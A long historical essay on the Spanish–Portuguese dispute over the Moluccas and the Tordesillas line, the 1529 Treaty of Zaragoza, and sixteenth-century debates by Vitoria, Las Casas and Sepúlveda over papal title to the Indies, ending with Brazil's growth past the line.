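In the early sixteenth century, Europe's cloves came from a few small islands west of Halmahera, in the east of present-day Indonesia. The Portuguese took Malacca, the main port on the way there, in 1511, and soon sent ships to look for the islands. By 1512 Francisco Serrão, a captain who had lost his ship, was living on Ternate as an ally of its ruler. The Portuguese had sailed east, as the Treaty of Tordesillas allowed, but so far that they might have entered Castile's zone from the other side. People were already saying so in 1512, and that autumn the Portuguese ambassador in Spain learned to his alarm that King Ferdinand was planning an expedition to seize the islands.

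### Did the line go round the globe?

The treaty of 1494 could be read in two ways. One reading, which Jaime Ferrer had shared, was that the line only marked where the two crowns' ships parted in the Atlantic, so the Moluccas belonged to whoever got there first. The other was that the line continued around the far side of the globe and divided the world into equal halves, so the islands belonged to the crown whose half they lay in, regardless of who had arrived first.

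Pope Leo X favoured the first reading in the bull *Praecelsae devotionis* ("of lofty devotion") of 3 November 1514. He renewed the Portuguese grants of 1452 to 1481 and added whatever Portugal took from unbelievers "in any place or region whatsoever", even if nobody in Europe yet knew of it. He set no eastern limit, so the Portuguese could keep land more than halfway round the world. Portugal had almost certainly asked for the bull because it doubted that the Moluccas, or even Malacca, lay on its side of a line round the globe. But Alexander VI had given Castile much the same freedom in *Dudum siquidem* (1493), so both crowns now had papal grants that could cover the same islands.

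Both crowns eventually argued as if the Tordesillas line continued around the other side of the globe. Each probably preferred a limit there to none, because without one Spanish ships could have sailed west as far as India, and Portuguese ships could have sailed east as far as the Pacific coast of America.

### Magellan and the meaning of "found"

Ferdinand Magellan, a Portuguese captain who had served in the East, thought King Manuel had rewarded him badly. In 1518 he persuaded Charles of Spain, soon to be Emperor Charles V, that the Moluccas lay in Spain's half and that he could reach them by sailing west. Charles assured Manuel that the expedition would respect Portugal's zone, but Manuel's agents still tried unsuccessfully to stop it.

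Magellan died in the Philippines in April 1521. In November the survivors reached Tidore, Ternate's neighbour and rival. Local rulers made treaties with them and accepted Charles as their lord. One ship, the *Victoria*, returned to Spain round Africa in September 1522 with a valuable cargo of cloves. The Portuguese had arrested some of its crew in the Cape Verde Islands and sent four caravels after it. In the Moluccas they destroyed the Spanish trading post and seized the other surviving ship, the *Trinidad*, which had been forced back while trying to cross the Pacific to America.

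The two courts then argued about which crown had to request the islands from the other. Under the Treaty of Tordesillas, a crown whose ships found land on the other's side had to hand it over. Portugal claimed to have found the Moluccas and argued that, even if they lay in Spain's half, Charles had to request them from Portugal rather than take them.

Charles turned the same clause against Portugal in a letter of December 1523, translated in *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803* (Blair and Robertson, 1903). He argued that "to find required possession", because nobody can hand over land he does not hold. Spain held the Moluccas, he said, so Portugal had to ask for them. This is a reasonable reading of the clause, but Charles's facts were poor. He denied knowing of any Portuguese in the islands, although Serrão had lived there for years and the Portuguese had begun a fort on Ternate in 1522.

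Charles had also suggested that Pope Adrian VI send a ship on a joint survey and act as umpire. Adrian had been Charles's tutor and his regent in Spain, so Portugal had good reason to refuse.

### The conference of 1524

On 19 February 1524, at Vitoria, the two crowns agreed to put the dispute to experts. Each would appoint three astrologers and three pilots to decide who owned the islands, and three lawyers to decide who possessed them. If the experts settled ownership, they would not need to decide possession. They had until the end of May, and neither crown could send a trading fleet to the Moluccas before then.

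The Spanish and Portuguese deputies first met on 11 April on a bridge over the Caya, the border river, and afterwards alternated between Badajoz in Spain and Elvas in Portugal. Spain's deputies included Ferdinand Columbus and Juan Sebastián Elcano, who had brought the *Victoria* home. Sebastian Cabot and the mapmaker Diogo Ribeiro came as advisers. The Portuguese objected at once to Simón de Alcazaba, a Portuguese in Spanish service who had sailed in the East. Charles replaced him, and Portugal withdrew a deputy who was probably a Spaniard.

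The lawyers argued for seven weeks without opening their case, because neither side would be the plaintiff. A plaintiff would have had to prove his claim and would have seemed to admit that the other side held the islands. The Portuguese said their king had held the islands for more than ten years and offered witnesses. The Spanish lawyers refused to hear witnesses before someone had brought a suit.

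The astrologers and pilots did at least discuss measurements. They disagreed first about which of the Cape Verde Islands to measure from. The Spanish chose Santo Antão, the westernmost, and the Portuguese chose Sal and Boa Vista, in the east. John II of Portugal had wanted the line as far west as possible in 1494, and the Spanish deputies cited this in support of their choice. They also noticed that a Portuguese globe already had a line 21½ degrees west of Santo Antão, where Spain said it should be. According to the Spanish, the Portuguese told the notaries to record the line only as a reddish band like many others on the globe.

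The choice of island moved the line by about four degrees by either side's figures. When the two sides compared globes on 28 May, their distances from Sal to the Moluccas differed by 46 degrees.

| | Portuguese deputies | Spanish deputies | Modern map |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Sal east to the Moluccas | 137° | 183° | about 150° |
| From the line east to the Moluccas | about 159° | 210° | about 174° |
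| Position of the islands | 21° inside Portugal's half | 30° inside Spain's half | 6° inside Portugal's half |

The Portuguese figure of 159 degrees assumes that 370 leagues come to 22 degrees, and the last column puts the line at 46½° W.

The Spanish deputies measured westwards from Sal and put the Moluccas 177 degrees away. Portugal's figure, measured eastwards, was 137 degrees, so the two added up to 314 degrees instead of 360. The Spanish concluded that the Portuguese had shortened their route, and produced pilots who swore that it had once been longer on Portuguese maps. One Portuguese deputy, Master Margallo, had even published a book that placed the islands in Spain's half. But the missing 46 degrees did not establish which measurement was wrong. On a modern map, the Portuguese figure was about 13 degrees short. The Spanish figure was about 33 degrees short, because Elcano and his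 companions had judged the Pacific to be much narrower than it is.

Ribeiro's map contains a similar error, placing the Moluccas much too far east. Macmillan's *World Map of Diogo Ribeiro, 1529* attributes this to Spain's interest in the negotiations. That may be right, although dead reckoning across an unknown ocean could also have produced the error by accident. Some of Spain's advisers were certainly thinking about the result they wanted. Cabot, the friar Tomás Durán and the pilot Juan Vespucci advised counting as few leagues to a degree as possible. This made the earth smaller in their calculations, so that the Portuguese voyage east took up more of its circumference and ended in Spain's half. They then accepted the sailors' usual figure of 17½ leagues, but argued that the islands were still Spanish.

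Ferdinand Columbus was more candid in a written opinion of 13 April, two days after the conference opened. He thought neither side could convince the other, and that "no sentence can at the present time be passed". He recommended that the crowns first send an expedition to measure the length of a degree, and then ships to measure the longitude. On 30 May the Portuguese proposed similar measurements, using eclipses and the moon's distance from the stars, and asked for another month. Columbus called this a delaying tactic, and the next day he read out the Spanish verdict that the islands lay 30 degrees inside Charles's half of the world.

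The Portuguese method was better, but the Spanish were probably right about Portugal's motive. Portugal had a fort in the Moluccas, while Spain had a fleet waiting at Corunna that could not sail until the conference ended. A contemporary on the Spanish side, translated in *History of Micronesia*, described the Portuguese as "resolved not to give in on any point". The Spanish lawyer Cristóbal Vázquez de Acuña refused to extend the talks, and the conference closed on 31 May without a joint decision. *Exposición carto-bibliográfica*, an exhibition guide from Spain's national research council (CSIC), points out that the observations from Magellan's voyage could not show whose half the islands lay in. The crowns had also not provided an umpire to break a tie.

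### Whose half the islands were in

A meridian continues on the far side of the globe as its antimeridian, 180 degrees away. A line in the Atlantic at 46½° W therefore continues at 133½° E (180 − 46½). The Moluccas lie at about 127½° E, six degrees west of the antimeridian, which puts them on Portugal's side. They would have belonged to Spain only if the Atlantic line had been west of 52½° W.

| Atlantic line | Antimeridian | The Moluccas at 127½° E |
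|---|---|---|
| 42½° W (Cantino map) | 137½° E | Portuguese by 10° |
| 46½° W (close to the Spanish experts of 1524) | 133½° E | Portuguese by 6° |
| 49¾° W (Ribeiro map) | 130¼° E | Portuguese by 2¾° |
| 52½° W | 127½° E | On the boundary |

Harrisse placed estimates of the treaty line on the real earth, and none lies far enough west to put the Moluccas in Spain's half. Even the line that Spain's experts chose in 1524 left the islands in Portugal's half. Spain could argue its claim only because nobody could measure the distance to them.

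The calculation also set each crown's interests in Brazil against its interests in Asia. For each degree the Atlantic line moved west, Portugal gained a degree of Brazil and lost a degree of Asia, and Spain did the reverse. Moving the line from 46½° to 52½° W would have given Portugal a strip about 670 kilometres wide at the equator, but it would have put the Moluccas at the limit of Portugal's claim. In 1524 both sides put Asia first. The Portuguese argued for a line farther east, which would have reduced their share of Brazil, and the Spanish for one farther west.

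Ferdinand Columbus thought his colleagues were making a mistake. He told Spain's lawyers that the treaty had never divided the world into equal parts. People had heard that the two crowns "had divided the world between themselves" and assumed that the shares were equal. If the line did not continue round the globe, pushing it west gave away land in Brazil and gained nothing in Asia. He already believed that Spain also had a right to Persia, Arabia and India, and he argued this again in 1534. Charles wrote on 7 May that he had sent the lawyers instructions on this advice, but six days later the deputies, including Columbus, still voted to measure from Santo Antão.

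### Fighting in the islands

The fleet of seven ships left Corunna in July 1525 under García Jofre de Loaysa. Loaysa and Elcano died in the Pacific, and only the flagship reached the Moluccas, at the start of 1527, with about a hundred men. They settled on Tidore, whose ruler welcomed them because the Portuguese had attacked him for receiving Magellan's men. The Portuguese held Ternate, a few kilometres away, and for nearly three years the two small garrisons raided each other with the help of the rival islanders.

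A ship from Mexico under Álvaro de Saavedra brought the Spanish a few more men in 1528. Saavedra tried twice to sail back for reinforcements, but contrary winds forced the ship to return both times, and he died on the second attempt. Spanish ships could reach the Moluccas from America but had not found a way back, so they could get home only round Africa, through waters that Portugal controlled. In October 1529 the Portuguese and their allies captured the fort on Tidore from defenders who did not know that Charles had sold his claim six months earlier.

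### Why Charles V sold

Negotiations had continued in Spain after the conference. In 1525 and 1526 the two courts discussed a new panel of experts, this time with umpires to settle any disagreement. They could not agree on whether ships should keep sailing in the meantime, and never concluded the proposed treaty.

By early 1527 Charles urgently needed money and was considering selling or pawning his claim to John III of Portugal. He also tried to interest Henry VIII of England in buying it. The next year he was at war with both France and England and had to pay for a journey to Italy for his coronation. He had lost most of two fleets pursuing the claim and had received one profitable cargo. He wanted Portugal's support in the war, and the two kings had recently married each other's sisters. His envoy in Lisbon, Lope Hurtado, thought John would be more willing to pay for the islands because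 he did not want to endanger his trade by joining the fighting.

The Cortes, the parliament of Castile, wanted to keep the spice trade. In 1523 Charles had promised it not to give up the islands, and its members protested again at Madrid in 1528. John III wanted the Cortes to approve any sale, presumably so that no later king of Spain could call it invalid. Charles asked the lawyers of his Royal Council, who decided that he did not need the Cortes's consent because he could buy the claim back later. In the final treaty he set aside the Cortes's petition of 1525 "by his royal and absolute power".

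### The treaty of 22 April 1529

At Zaragoza, Charles sold John all the rights he had or might have in the Moluccas, including ownership, navigation and trade, for 350,000 ducats, worth about 1.2 tonnes of gold. Portugal was to pay 150,000 ducats in Lisbon soon after receiving the ratified treaty, and the rest in Castile by the October fair at Medina del Campo.

Charles and his successors could cancel the sale at any time by returning the whole price, which would restore both crowns' previous rights. The treaty did not settle who owned the islands, and John could call for a new panel of astrologers and pilots to decide this at any time. If the panel decided for Portugal, Spain had to repay the money within four years. If it decided for Spain, Charles still had to return the money before he could take the islands. John was therefore paying to end Spain's claim without admitting that it was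 valid.

To show what Charles had sold, the negotiators drew a new line from pole to pole, 17 degrees east of the Moluccas. At 17½ leagues to a degree, this came to 297½ leagues. They thought the line passed through islands called Las Velas and Santo Thome, probably the Marianas. On a modern map, it would be at about 144½° E, very close to Guam.

The Treaty of Zaragoza avoided the main fault of the 1494 treaty by tying its line to a chart. Both kings would sign and seal copies of a chart based on the official one at Seville, marked with the Moluccas and the new line. While the contract lasted, the islands would count as lying where the chart showed them, even if "in truth" they lay farther east or west. Nobody had to measure longitude to know what the parties had agreed, although a captain at sea would still have had trouble telling when he crossed the line.

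Spanish subjects could not sail or trade west of the line, and the Portuguese could punish violators as pirates. The treaty excused captains who crossed in a storm or by mistake, provided they left when they could. Any land they found there belonged to Portugal. If Charles himself sent ships across, he lost the right to buy back his claim. When spices of uncertain origin reached either kingdom, officials had to hold them until a joint expedition found out which side they came from.

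Portugal could keep and repair its fort on Ternate but not enlarge it. It could not build another in the Moluccas, within twenty leagues of them, or between them and the new line. These limits protected Charles's right to buy back the claim, which would have been worth little if Portugal had filled the islands with forts.

Castilian law let a seller challenge a sale if he received less than half of what the thing was worth. Charles therefore declared that his rights were worth more than twice what John was paying, and gave him the difference as a gift. Neither side could reliably value the claim, so the declaration is better evidence of careful drafting than of a low price. If the islands were in Portugal's half, John paid for something he already owned, though he also got rid of a rival his captains were still fighting.

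### Why the shares were 191 and 169 degrees

The negotiators of 1529 put their line 17 degrees east of the Moluccas, at 144½° E. Popular accounts often call it the antimeridian of the 1494 line, but the antimeridian of a line at 46½° W is only six degrees east of the islands. The difference added 11 degrees to Portugal's half, giving Portugal 191 degrees and Spain 169.

The negotiators at Zaragoza were arranging the sale of Spain's claim to the Moluccas, and wanted a boundary far enough east to keep Spanish ships away from the islands. They did not set out to give Portugal the larger share of the world. The exact shares depend on the position of the Atlantic line, which the crowns had still not fixed. The eastern boundary now depended on the position of the Moluccas instead, so while the sale stood, Portugal no longer risked losing anything in Asia by pushing for a line farther west in Brazil.

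Many Castilians disliked the treaty. In 1548 the Cortes asked Charles to let the kingdom itself buy back the claim, if only to gain six years of the spice trade. Neither he nor any of his successors did so.

### Spain in the Philippines

The Philippines lie between about 117 and 127 degrees east, well west of the line of 1529, and would also have been in Portugal's half if the crowns had used the true antimeridian. Magellan had claimed them for Spain in 1521, but the treaty does not name them, and they produced no cloves. In 1542 Ruy López de Villalobos led a colonising expedition there from Mexico. The Portuguese governor of the Moluccas demanded that he leave, citing the treaty, and hunger soon forced his men to leave.

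Philip II tried again in the 1560s. Andrés de Urdaneta, a friar who had fought on Tidore as a young man, warned him that the Philippines fell within the area Philip's father had pledged to Portugal. Philip sent the expedition anyway, and in 1565 Miguel López de Legazpi founded a settlement at Cebu, about twenty degrees on the Portuguese side of the line. The settlement ended Spain's right under the 1529 treaty to buy back the Moluccas. Also in 1565, Urdaneta sailed far enough north to find winds that carried him back to Mexico, so Spain could at last supply a colony in Asia from America.

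A Portuguese fleet under Gonzalo Pereira blockaded Cebu on 31 October 1568, hoping to starve the Spanish out. Legazpi's men held on while typhoid spread through the Portuguese ships. Pereira gave up on 1 January 1569 and sailed for the Moluccas. Portugal still had its claim to the Philippines under the treaty when Philip took the Portuguese crown in 1580.

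## Did the pope have the right to give the Indies away?

In their long dispute over the line, Spain and Portugal never considered whether the people on either side of it already owned the land. Spain's claim to the Indies, as the Spanish called the Americas, began with the papal donation of 1493. Manero Salvador (2009) notes that medieval lawyers accepted a papal grant as valid title to a kingdom. But the pope could give away only what was his, and church lawyers had disagreed since the thirteenth century about whether that included the lands of people who had never been Christian.

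### Innocent IV and Hostiensis

Pope Innocent IV (1243–1254), a leading expert in church law, held that unbelievers could own property and govern themselves without sin. In Latin passages printed in Muldoon's *John Wyclif and the Rights of the Infidels* (1980), he reasoned that God had made property and government for every rational creature, just as he makes the sun rise on good and bad people alike. He held that neither the pope nor any other Christian could take them from people merely for being unbelievers.

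Innocent also made large exceptions. He argued that crusaders could retake the Holy Land because a Roman emperor had once won it in a just war, and the pope now held the emperor's rights there. He thought the pope had authority over everyone in law, if not in practice, and could punish pagans who broke the law of nature, the moral rules that people can know without the Bible. The pope could also order pagan rulers to admit preachers and punish those who refused.

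Innocent's pupil Henry of Segusio, known as Hostiensis because he became cardinal of Ostia, took a harsher view. He wrote that when Christ came, all lawful rule passed from unbelievers to the faithful. He thought the Church should tolerate unbelievers who recognised its lordship, since it could not force them to believe, but that those who did not recognise it had no such protection.

Europeans argued over these opinions long before they reached America. At the Council of Constance (1414–1418), the Polish lawyer Paulus Vladimiri attacked Hostiensis's view in Poland's dispute with the Teutonic Knights, who had been conquering the pagans of the Baltic. In 1436 King Edward of Portugal made a different argument for taking the Canaries, describing the islanders as almost wild men who lived like cattle, with no religion, laws, ships, writing, metal or money.

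### The Requerimiento

In December 1511 the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos told the settlers of Hispaniola from the pulpit that they had no right to treat the Indians as they did. King Ferdinand called together theologians and lawyers to discuss the matter. In 1513 one of the lawyers, Palacios Rubios, wrote the *Requerimiento* ("summons"), a speech for Spanish captains to read out before they attacked. It set out Castile's claim and ordered the listeners to accept it.

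The Early Caribbean Digital Archive's *What Did El Requerimiento Say?* gives the speech in English and Spanish. The captain begins with the creation of the first man and woman. He then says that God put St Peter in charge of all people, "under whatever law, sect, or belief they should be", and that the popes succeeded him. He adds that one pope gave "these isles and Tierra-firme" (the mainland) to the rulers of Castile, and that his listeners may see the documents. He mentions only this donation, although the archive's introduction describes his claim as an appeal to the Treaty of Tordesillas.

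He then calls on his listeners to accept the Church as ruler of the world, and the king and queen as their lords in the pope's place, and to let priests preach. If they agree, they will keep their families and lands, and nobody will force them to become Christians. If they refuse or delay, the Spanish will make war on them, enslave them with their wives and children, and take their goods. He says any deaths will be their own fault. Finally, the captain asks the notary for a written record that he has read the text out.

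The captain threatens to treat those who refuse as "vassals who do not obey". In his view, they were already Castile's subjects before they heard the speech, so fighting back was rebellion. He based this claim on the authority of a pope they had never heard of, and only a Christian had any reason to accept that authority.

The Spanish copy names the speaker as Dávila, presumably Pedrarias Dávila, who took a fleet to Panama in 1514. According to the introduction to another English text of Palacios Rubios's speech, the Spanish read it in Spanish, sometimes to sleeping villages and often out of earshot. Its real use was to clear the captain of blame in Spain.

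The friar and historian Las Casas traced the speech to what he called the error of Hostiensis. Most historians have agreed, but Muldoon argues that they are wrong. In a treatise on the new lands, Palacios Rubios cited Innocent for the rule that unbelievers lawfully own property and do not lose it through unbelief alone. The speech also follows the outline of two letters that Innocent sent to the ruler of the Mongols in 1245. Muldoon is probably right about property, since the captain promises to leave people their lands. But on the question of who should rule, Palacios Rubios was closer to Hostiensis, who, unlike Innocent, allowed war against unbelievers merely for refusing to recognise the pope as their lord.

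### *Sublimis Deus*

In the 1530s people in Spain and Mexico were arguing about whether the Indians were rational enough to become Christians, and the crown kept changing the law on enslaving them. Pope Paul III answered on 2 June 1537 in the bull *Sublimis Deus* ("the sublime God"). He declared that the Indians were truly human and able to receive the faith. He said that neither they nor any people Christians discovered later should lose their freedom or property, even if they stayed outside the Church, and that Christians should convert them by preaching and by living good lives.

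Paul did not mention the donation of 1493, so Castile could accept everything in the bull and still claim sovereignty over the Indies. In a separate letter, he had told the Archbishop of Toledo to excommunicate anyone who enslaved Indians. Charles V objected that this interfered with his authority, and in 1538 Paul cancelled the letter, which removed the penalty but left the bull's teaching in place.

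### Vitoria's case against the donation

Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican, held the main chair of theology at Salamanca. He gave a public lecture, usually known as *De Indis* ("on the Indians"), on the right by which Spain ruled the Indians. *Defending Empire* dates the lecture to January 1539. Vitoria thought the question belonged to theologians, because the Indians had never been subject to the human laws that jurists studied.

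In *The First Relectio*, Vitoria began by asking whether the Indians had truly owned their property and governed themselves before the Spanish came. He argued that because they had been in peaceful possession, anyone who denied them these rights had to show why. He considered whether sin, unbelief or a lack of reason could have kept them from having such rights.

Vitoria argued that neither sin nor unbelief prevented the Indians from owning property or ruling themselves. The Council of Constance had condemned the English theologian John Wyclif for teaching that nobody in mortal sin could be a lord, and Christians accepted that Jews and Muslims owned their goods. Even a small child who cannot yet reason can own things, because he can be wronged. Vitoria thought the Indians plainly could reason, since they had orderly communities, marriage, magistrates, laws, workshops and trade. If they seemed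 stupid, he blamed their upbringing, and he remarked that many peasants in his own country were little different from animals.

If the Indians were owners, Spain needed a valid way to acquire what was theirs. Vitoria denied that a gift from the pope could be one. He argued that no natural, human or divine law made the pope the civil ruler of the world, and that Christ himself had probably not been one. Even if the pope held such power, he could not give it to a king, because it would belong to his office and the next pope could take it back.

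Vitoria agreed that a pope could intervene in worldly affairs when his spiritual duties required it. The pope could judge between Christian princes about to go to war, for example, and even depose a king. But St Paul had written that it was not his business to judge people outside the Church. Vitoria concluded that the pope had no spiritual authority over the Indians, and therefore no worldly authority over them either.

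Vitoria therefore concluded that the Spanish could not make war on people for rejecting the pope. He thought it absurd to say that the Indians could refuse Christ without punishment but had to accept his deputy. They did not have to believe in Christianity just because a stranger announced it, any more than they would have to believe a Muslim who announced Islam. Even if someone had preached to them well, their refusal would not justify a war, because war could only make them pretend to believe. He doubted that anyone had, because he had heard of "many scandals and cruel crimes" in the Indies but no miracles.

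He also rejected the claim that the Indians had agreed to serve the king of Spain. He argued that their consent was void because they had given it in fear, facing armed men, and perhaps without understanding what the Spanish wanted.

Vitoria argued in a few lines that a finder may keep what belongs to nobody, but that the Indies had owners. Discovery alone therefore gave Spain no right to the Indies "any more than if it had been they who had discovered us".

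### The grounds Vitoria accepted

In the last part of the lecture Vitoria listed ways in which Spain could lawfully have come to rule the Indians.

| Ground | What Spain could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Travel and trade | Visit, trade and settle, and fight if the Indians used force to prevent it | Do no harm, and try persuasion first |
| Preaching | Preach against the rulers' wishes, and fight to make it safe | Do not fight if war would hinder conversion |
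| Protection of converts | Defend them against forced return to idolatry, or rule them if the pope appointed a Christian king | Try other methods first, and have a reasonable cause |
| Defence of the innocent | Stop human sacrifice and cannibalism, if necessary by replacing rulers | Replace rulers only if nothing else works |
| Free choice | Rule a people whose majority chose the king of Spain | The choice must be voluntary |
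| Alliance | Help a wronged people in war and share the gains | The ally's war must be just |

He also discussed, without accepting or rejecting it, the claim that Spain could govern the Indians for their own good because they were incapable of governing themselves. He repeated reports that they had no proper laws or magistrates, which contradicts the first part of his lecture.

Vitoria denied that Alexander VI could give Castile the land in the Indies, but held that the pope could keep other Europeans out of it. In his view, the pope could reserve missions there to Spain, and even forbid other Christians to trade there, if this helped to spread the faith.

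Critics have objected that these grounds still allow conquest, and parts of the lecture support their objection. Vitoria thought it wrong for Spain to keep French merchants out simply to protect a profit. Yet he thought it fair for Spain alone to benefit from a discovery it had paid for, while Indian rulers could not keep out harmless Spanish traders. He also argued that the pope could replace the rulers of a largely Christian people even if the Spanish had used threats to convert that people, which gave the Spanish a reason to use the methods he had condemned.

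But Vitoria set strict limits on war. He recognised that the Indians might reasonably fear strange, armed and much more powerful men. If they attacked out of fear, the Spanish could defend themselves but could not seize cities or goods afterwards. Many first encounters must have gone this way, so a captain who obeyed Vitoria could seldom have used the right to trade to justify conquest.

The larger weakness is that Vitoria left Spain to decide whether it had met his conditions. He wrote that a prince fighting a just war is the judge of his enemies, and he did not examine which of the actual conquests had been lawful. He feared that the Spanish had gone further than the law allowed, but concluded that the king could not now give up governing the Indies because there were so many converts. Later defenders of empire admired him. *Defending Empire* quotes warm praise for him from Travers Twiss,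 a British lawyer who was paid by Leopold II of Belgium and defended his occupation of the Congo.

In November 1539 Charles V ordered the head of Vitoria's convent to stop the friars debating his right to the Indies and to collect whatever they had written about it.

### How Las Casas kept the bulls

Bartolomé de las Casas had held Indians as forced labourers in the Caribbean. He gave them up in 1514, later became a Dominican, and spent most of his life campaigning against the conquests. By the late 1540s his enemies were accusing him of denying the king's right to the Indies. In a short work he printed in 1552, he answered that the pope's donation was valid but that Spain had misused it.

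In *Treinta Proposiciones* ("Thirty Propositions"), Las Casas argued that no sin, not even idolatry, automatically took away unbelievers' lordships or goods. He saw the kings of Castile as overlords of the Indies, with the native kings and lords keeping their places beneath them. In his view, the pope had given Castile this position so that it would convert the people, and it had to do so as Christ had, with gentleness and good example. He held that subduing them by force first was against God's law.

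Native rulers owed obedience to Castile once they had freely accepted baptism. Before then, no court could punish them for refusing to obey. A cautious ruler might therefore have refused baptism just to avoid becoming subject to Castile. Las Casas seems to have seen this difficulty. In the 1560s, writing about the treasures taken from Peruvian tombs, he argued that the donation gave Spain only a claim to rule, which took effect when the people freely consented to it.

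Las Casas allowed the pope more power than Vitoria did, yet he left Spain with fewer grounds for war. His approach also had an advantage at court, because he could ask the king to obey the bull instead of telling him it was worthless.

### Sepúlveda and Las Casas at Valladolid

Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, Charles V's official chronicler and a translator of Aristotle, defended the conquests in a Latin dialogue, *Democrates secundus*. The universities of Alcalá and Salamanca advised against publishing it, and the Council of Castile refused him a licence. He had a shorter defence printed in Rome in 1550, and Charles ordered officials to collect the copies that reached Castile.

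Charles had both men argue their case before fourteen judges at Valladolid that year. Sepúlveda spoke for one session, and Las Casas read his manuscript aloud for five. Domingo de Soto, a judge and a colleague of Vitoria's, wrote a summary of both sides. Sepúlveda answered with twelve objections, and Las Casas wrote twelve replies. Las Casas had the whole record printed at Seville in 1552. Glanville, Lupher and Feile Tomes (2023), who translated all of it into English in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation*, point out that Las Casas published without a licence and added an introduction attacking Sepúlveda's dialogue.

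Soto's summary also appears in Las Casas's *Colección de las obras del venerable obispo de Chiapa*, which Juan Antonio Llorente edited in 1822, modernizing the Spanish. Soto explained that the judges wanted to find a way to spread the faith and bring the Indies under the king's rule while following Alexander's bull and keeping the king's conscience clear. They therefore took the bull as their starting point. Sepúlveda and Las Casas had narrowed the question further, to whether Spain could make war on the Indians in order to preach to them afterwards.

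Sepúlveda gave four reasons for war against the Indians: they deserved it for idolatry and other grave sins; they were slow-witted and naturally fit to serve; they would be easier to preach to once they were subjects; and war would save the victims of human sacrifice. *Sepúlveda y Las Casas ante el problema de la justicia* lists the papal bull as one of the four reasons instead of easier preaching. Sepúlveda closely connected the two, claiming in his written objections, in Las Casas's *Controversia Las Casas-Sepúlveda*, that Alexander had meant Spain to conquer first and preach later. He dismissed Paul III's bull of 1537 as aimed only at soldiers who enslaved Indians without the king's authority.

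Sepúlveda cited the Israelites' destruction of the Canaanites as evidence that God approved of war against idolaters. Las Casas replied that God had promised the Israelites that particular land, and had forbidden them to trouble the Egyptians and Edomites, who were idolaters too. He denied that the Indians were naturally servile, pointing to their laws, rulers and buildings. He thought conquest would make preaching harder, because people believe a preacher only when they trust him and see that he wants nothing from them. He also argued that a ruler who turned away preachers accompanied by armed men had given no cause for war.

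Human sacrifice was the hardest point for Las Casas. Vitoria had accepted it as a reason to intervene. Las Casas agreed that the Church had a duty to protect the innocent, but argued that it was better to let a few of them die than to start a war that would do more harm and might not save them. His argument depends on whether war would kill more people than sacrifice, and by 1550 he could cite half a century of Spanish wars as evidence.

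Las Casas and Sepúlveda could both find support in the bull, because Alexander had not said whether conquest or preaching should come first. Las Casas could point to the grant's stated purpose, and Sepúlveda to how Spain had used it since 1493. Sepúlveda, the best-known defender of the conquests, saw no need for the Requerimiento, the warning to the Indians before an attack. He told the Franciscan Alfonso de Castro in a letter that such warnings were of little use and that Alexander had not asked for them.

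The judges met again in 1551, but no joint verdict survives. Llorente wrote that they decided in favor of Las Casas, but he cited no document. Sepúlveda denounced the published record as rash, scandalous and heretical. His own dialogue was not printed until 1892.

### What changed in Spanish law

Las Casas had his greatest success before he faced Sepúlveda. In November 1542, after he and others had lobbied the court, Charles V issued the New Laws, which forbade the Spanish to enslave Indians for any reason, including rebellion. The laws also banned new grants of *encomienda*, which entitled a settler to the tribute or labour of a group of Indians, and returned existing grants to the crown when their holders died. Settlers in Peru rebelled. Charles withdrew the rule on inheritance in 1545, and the rebels killed the viceroy in 1546. The *encomienda* continued for generations.

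In April 1550 Charles took the unusual step of ordering a halt to new conquests until the judges at Valladolid had advised him whether conquest was just. The halt did not apply to land already taken, and within a few years the crown was licensing expeditions again.

Philip II's ordinances of 1573 on new discoveries and settlements were closer to what Las Casas wanted. Philip told officials to write of "pacification" instead of "conquest", and to win people over with trade, gifts and preaching. Captains no longer had to read out the Requerimiento. But if the inhabitants still opposed a settlement, the Spanish could build it anyway and use as much force as they needed to protect it, much as Vitoria had allowed. By then Spain had held Mexico for fifty years and Peru for forty. On the remaining frontiers the rules weakened under pressure, and in 1608 Philip III allowed the enslavement of Mapuche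 rebels captured in Chile.

The Spanish crown never stopped citing the pope's donation as a basis for its rule in the Indies. Juan de Solórzano Pereira, a former judge in Lima, gave the fullest defence of it in *De Indiarum iure* ("on the law of the Indies", 1629–1639). He argued that a pope could transfer pagan lands to a Christian king for the sake of conversion, and that Alexander had given Castile full sovereignty, not just charge of the missions. By then Spain had to answer other Europeans as well as its own friars, because the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had used Vitoria's arguments in *The Free Sea* (1609) to deny that a pope could give Portugal the East. In 1642 Rome put part of Solórzano's work on its list of forbidden books because it allowed the king too much control over the Church in the Indies. The collected laws of the Indies, published in 1680, still listed the donation first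 among the king's titles to rule there.

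## How Brazil grew past the line

By 1680, Portuguese subjects had been raiding and settling on Spain's side of the line for decades, despite Spain's title from the pope. In January of that year, Portuguese soldiers began building a fortified town opposite Buenos Aires, at about 58° W, more than ten degrees west of where Spain's experts had put the line in 1524. In 1750 the two crowns gave up the line and agreed on a border based mainly on the land each side held.

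### The size of Portugal's share

Brazil covers about 8.5 million square kilometres. On a modern map, roughly 2 million of these are east of 46½° W and about 2.6 million are east of 48½° W, so the treaty of 1494 gave Portugal between a quarter and a third of the present country. Cintra (2012) says in *O Mapa das Cortes e as Fronteiras do Brasil* that the border of 1750 roughly tripled Brazil's area, which is close to the higher figure. Belém, Manaus, Brasília and Porto Alegre are all west of 46½° W, and São Paulo is almost on it.

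The Portuguese crown at first kept fairly close to the line when it granted land. Between 1534 and 1536 John III divided the coast into hereditary captaincies, the southernmost of which ended near Laguna, at 48°43′ W. Two years before the first grants, Martim Afonso de Sousa had put up a marker much farther south, near today's Punta del Este in Uruguay, but the king granted no land there. Portuguese mapmakers claimed more territory. According to Cintra, King Manuel ordered them in 1519 to distort their charts so that the whole basin of the Río de la Plata seemed to be Portuguese, and many later maps placed the line west of Buenos Aires.

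### Raids from São Paulo

Spain had little reason to settle the interior. Its wealth in South America came from Andean silver, which it shipped through Lima and Panama, and it restricted trade through Buenos Aires to keep silver from leaving that way. Between the mountains and the line it had a few poor towns and, from about 1610, the missions of the Jesuits, a Catholic religious order. The Jesuits gathered thousands of Guaraní into villages in Guairá, now in the Brazilian state of Paraná, and from 1626 in Tape, now in Rio Grande do Sul.

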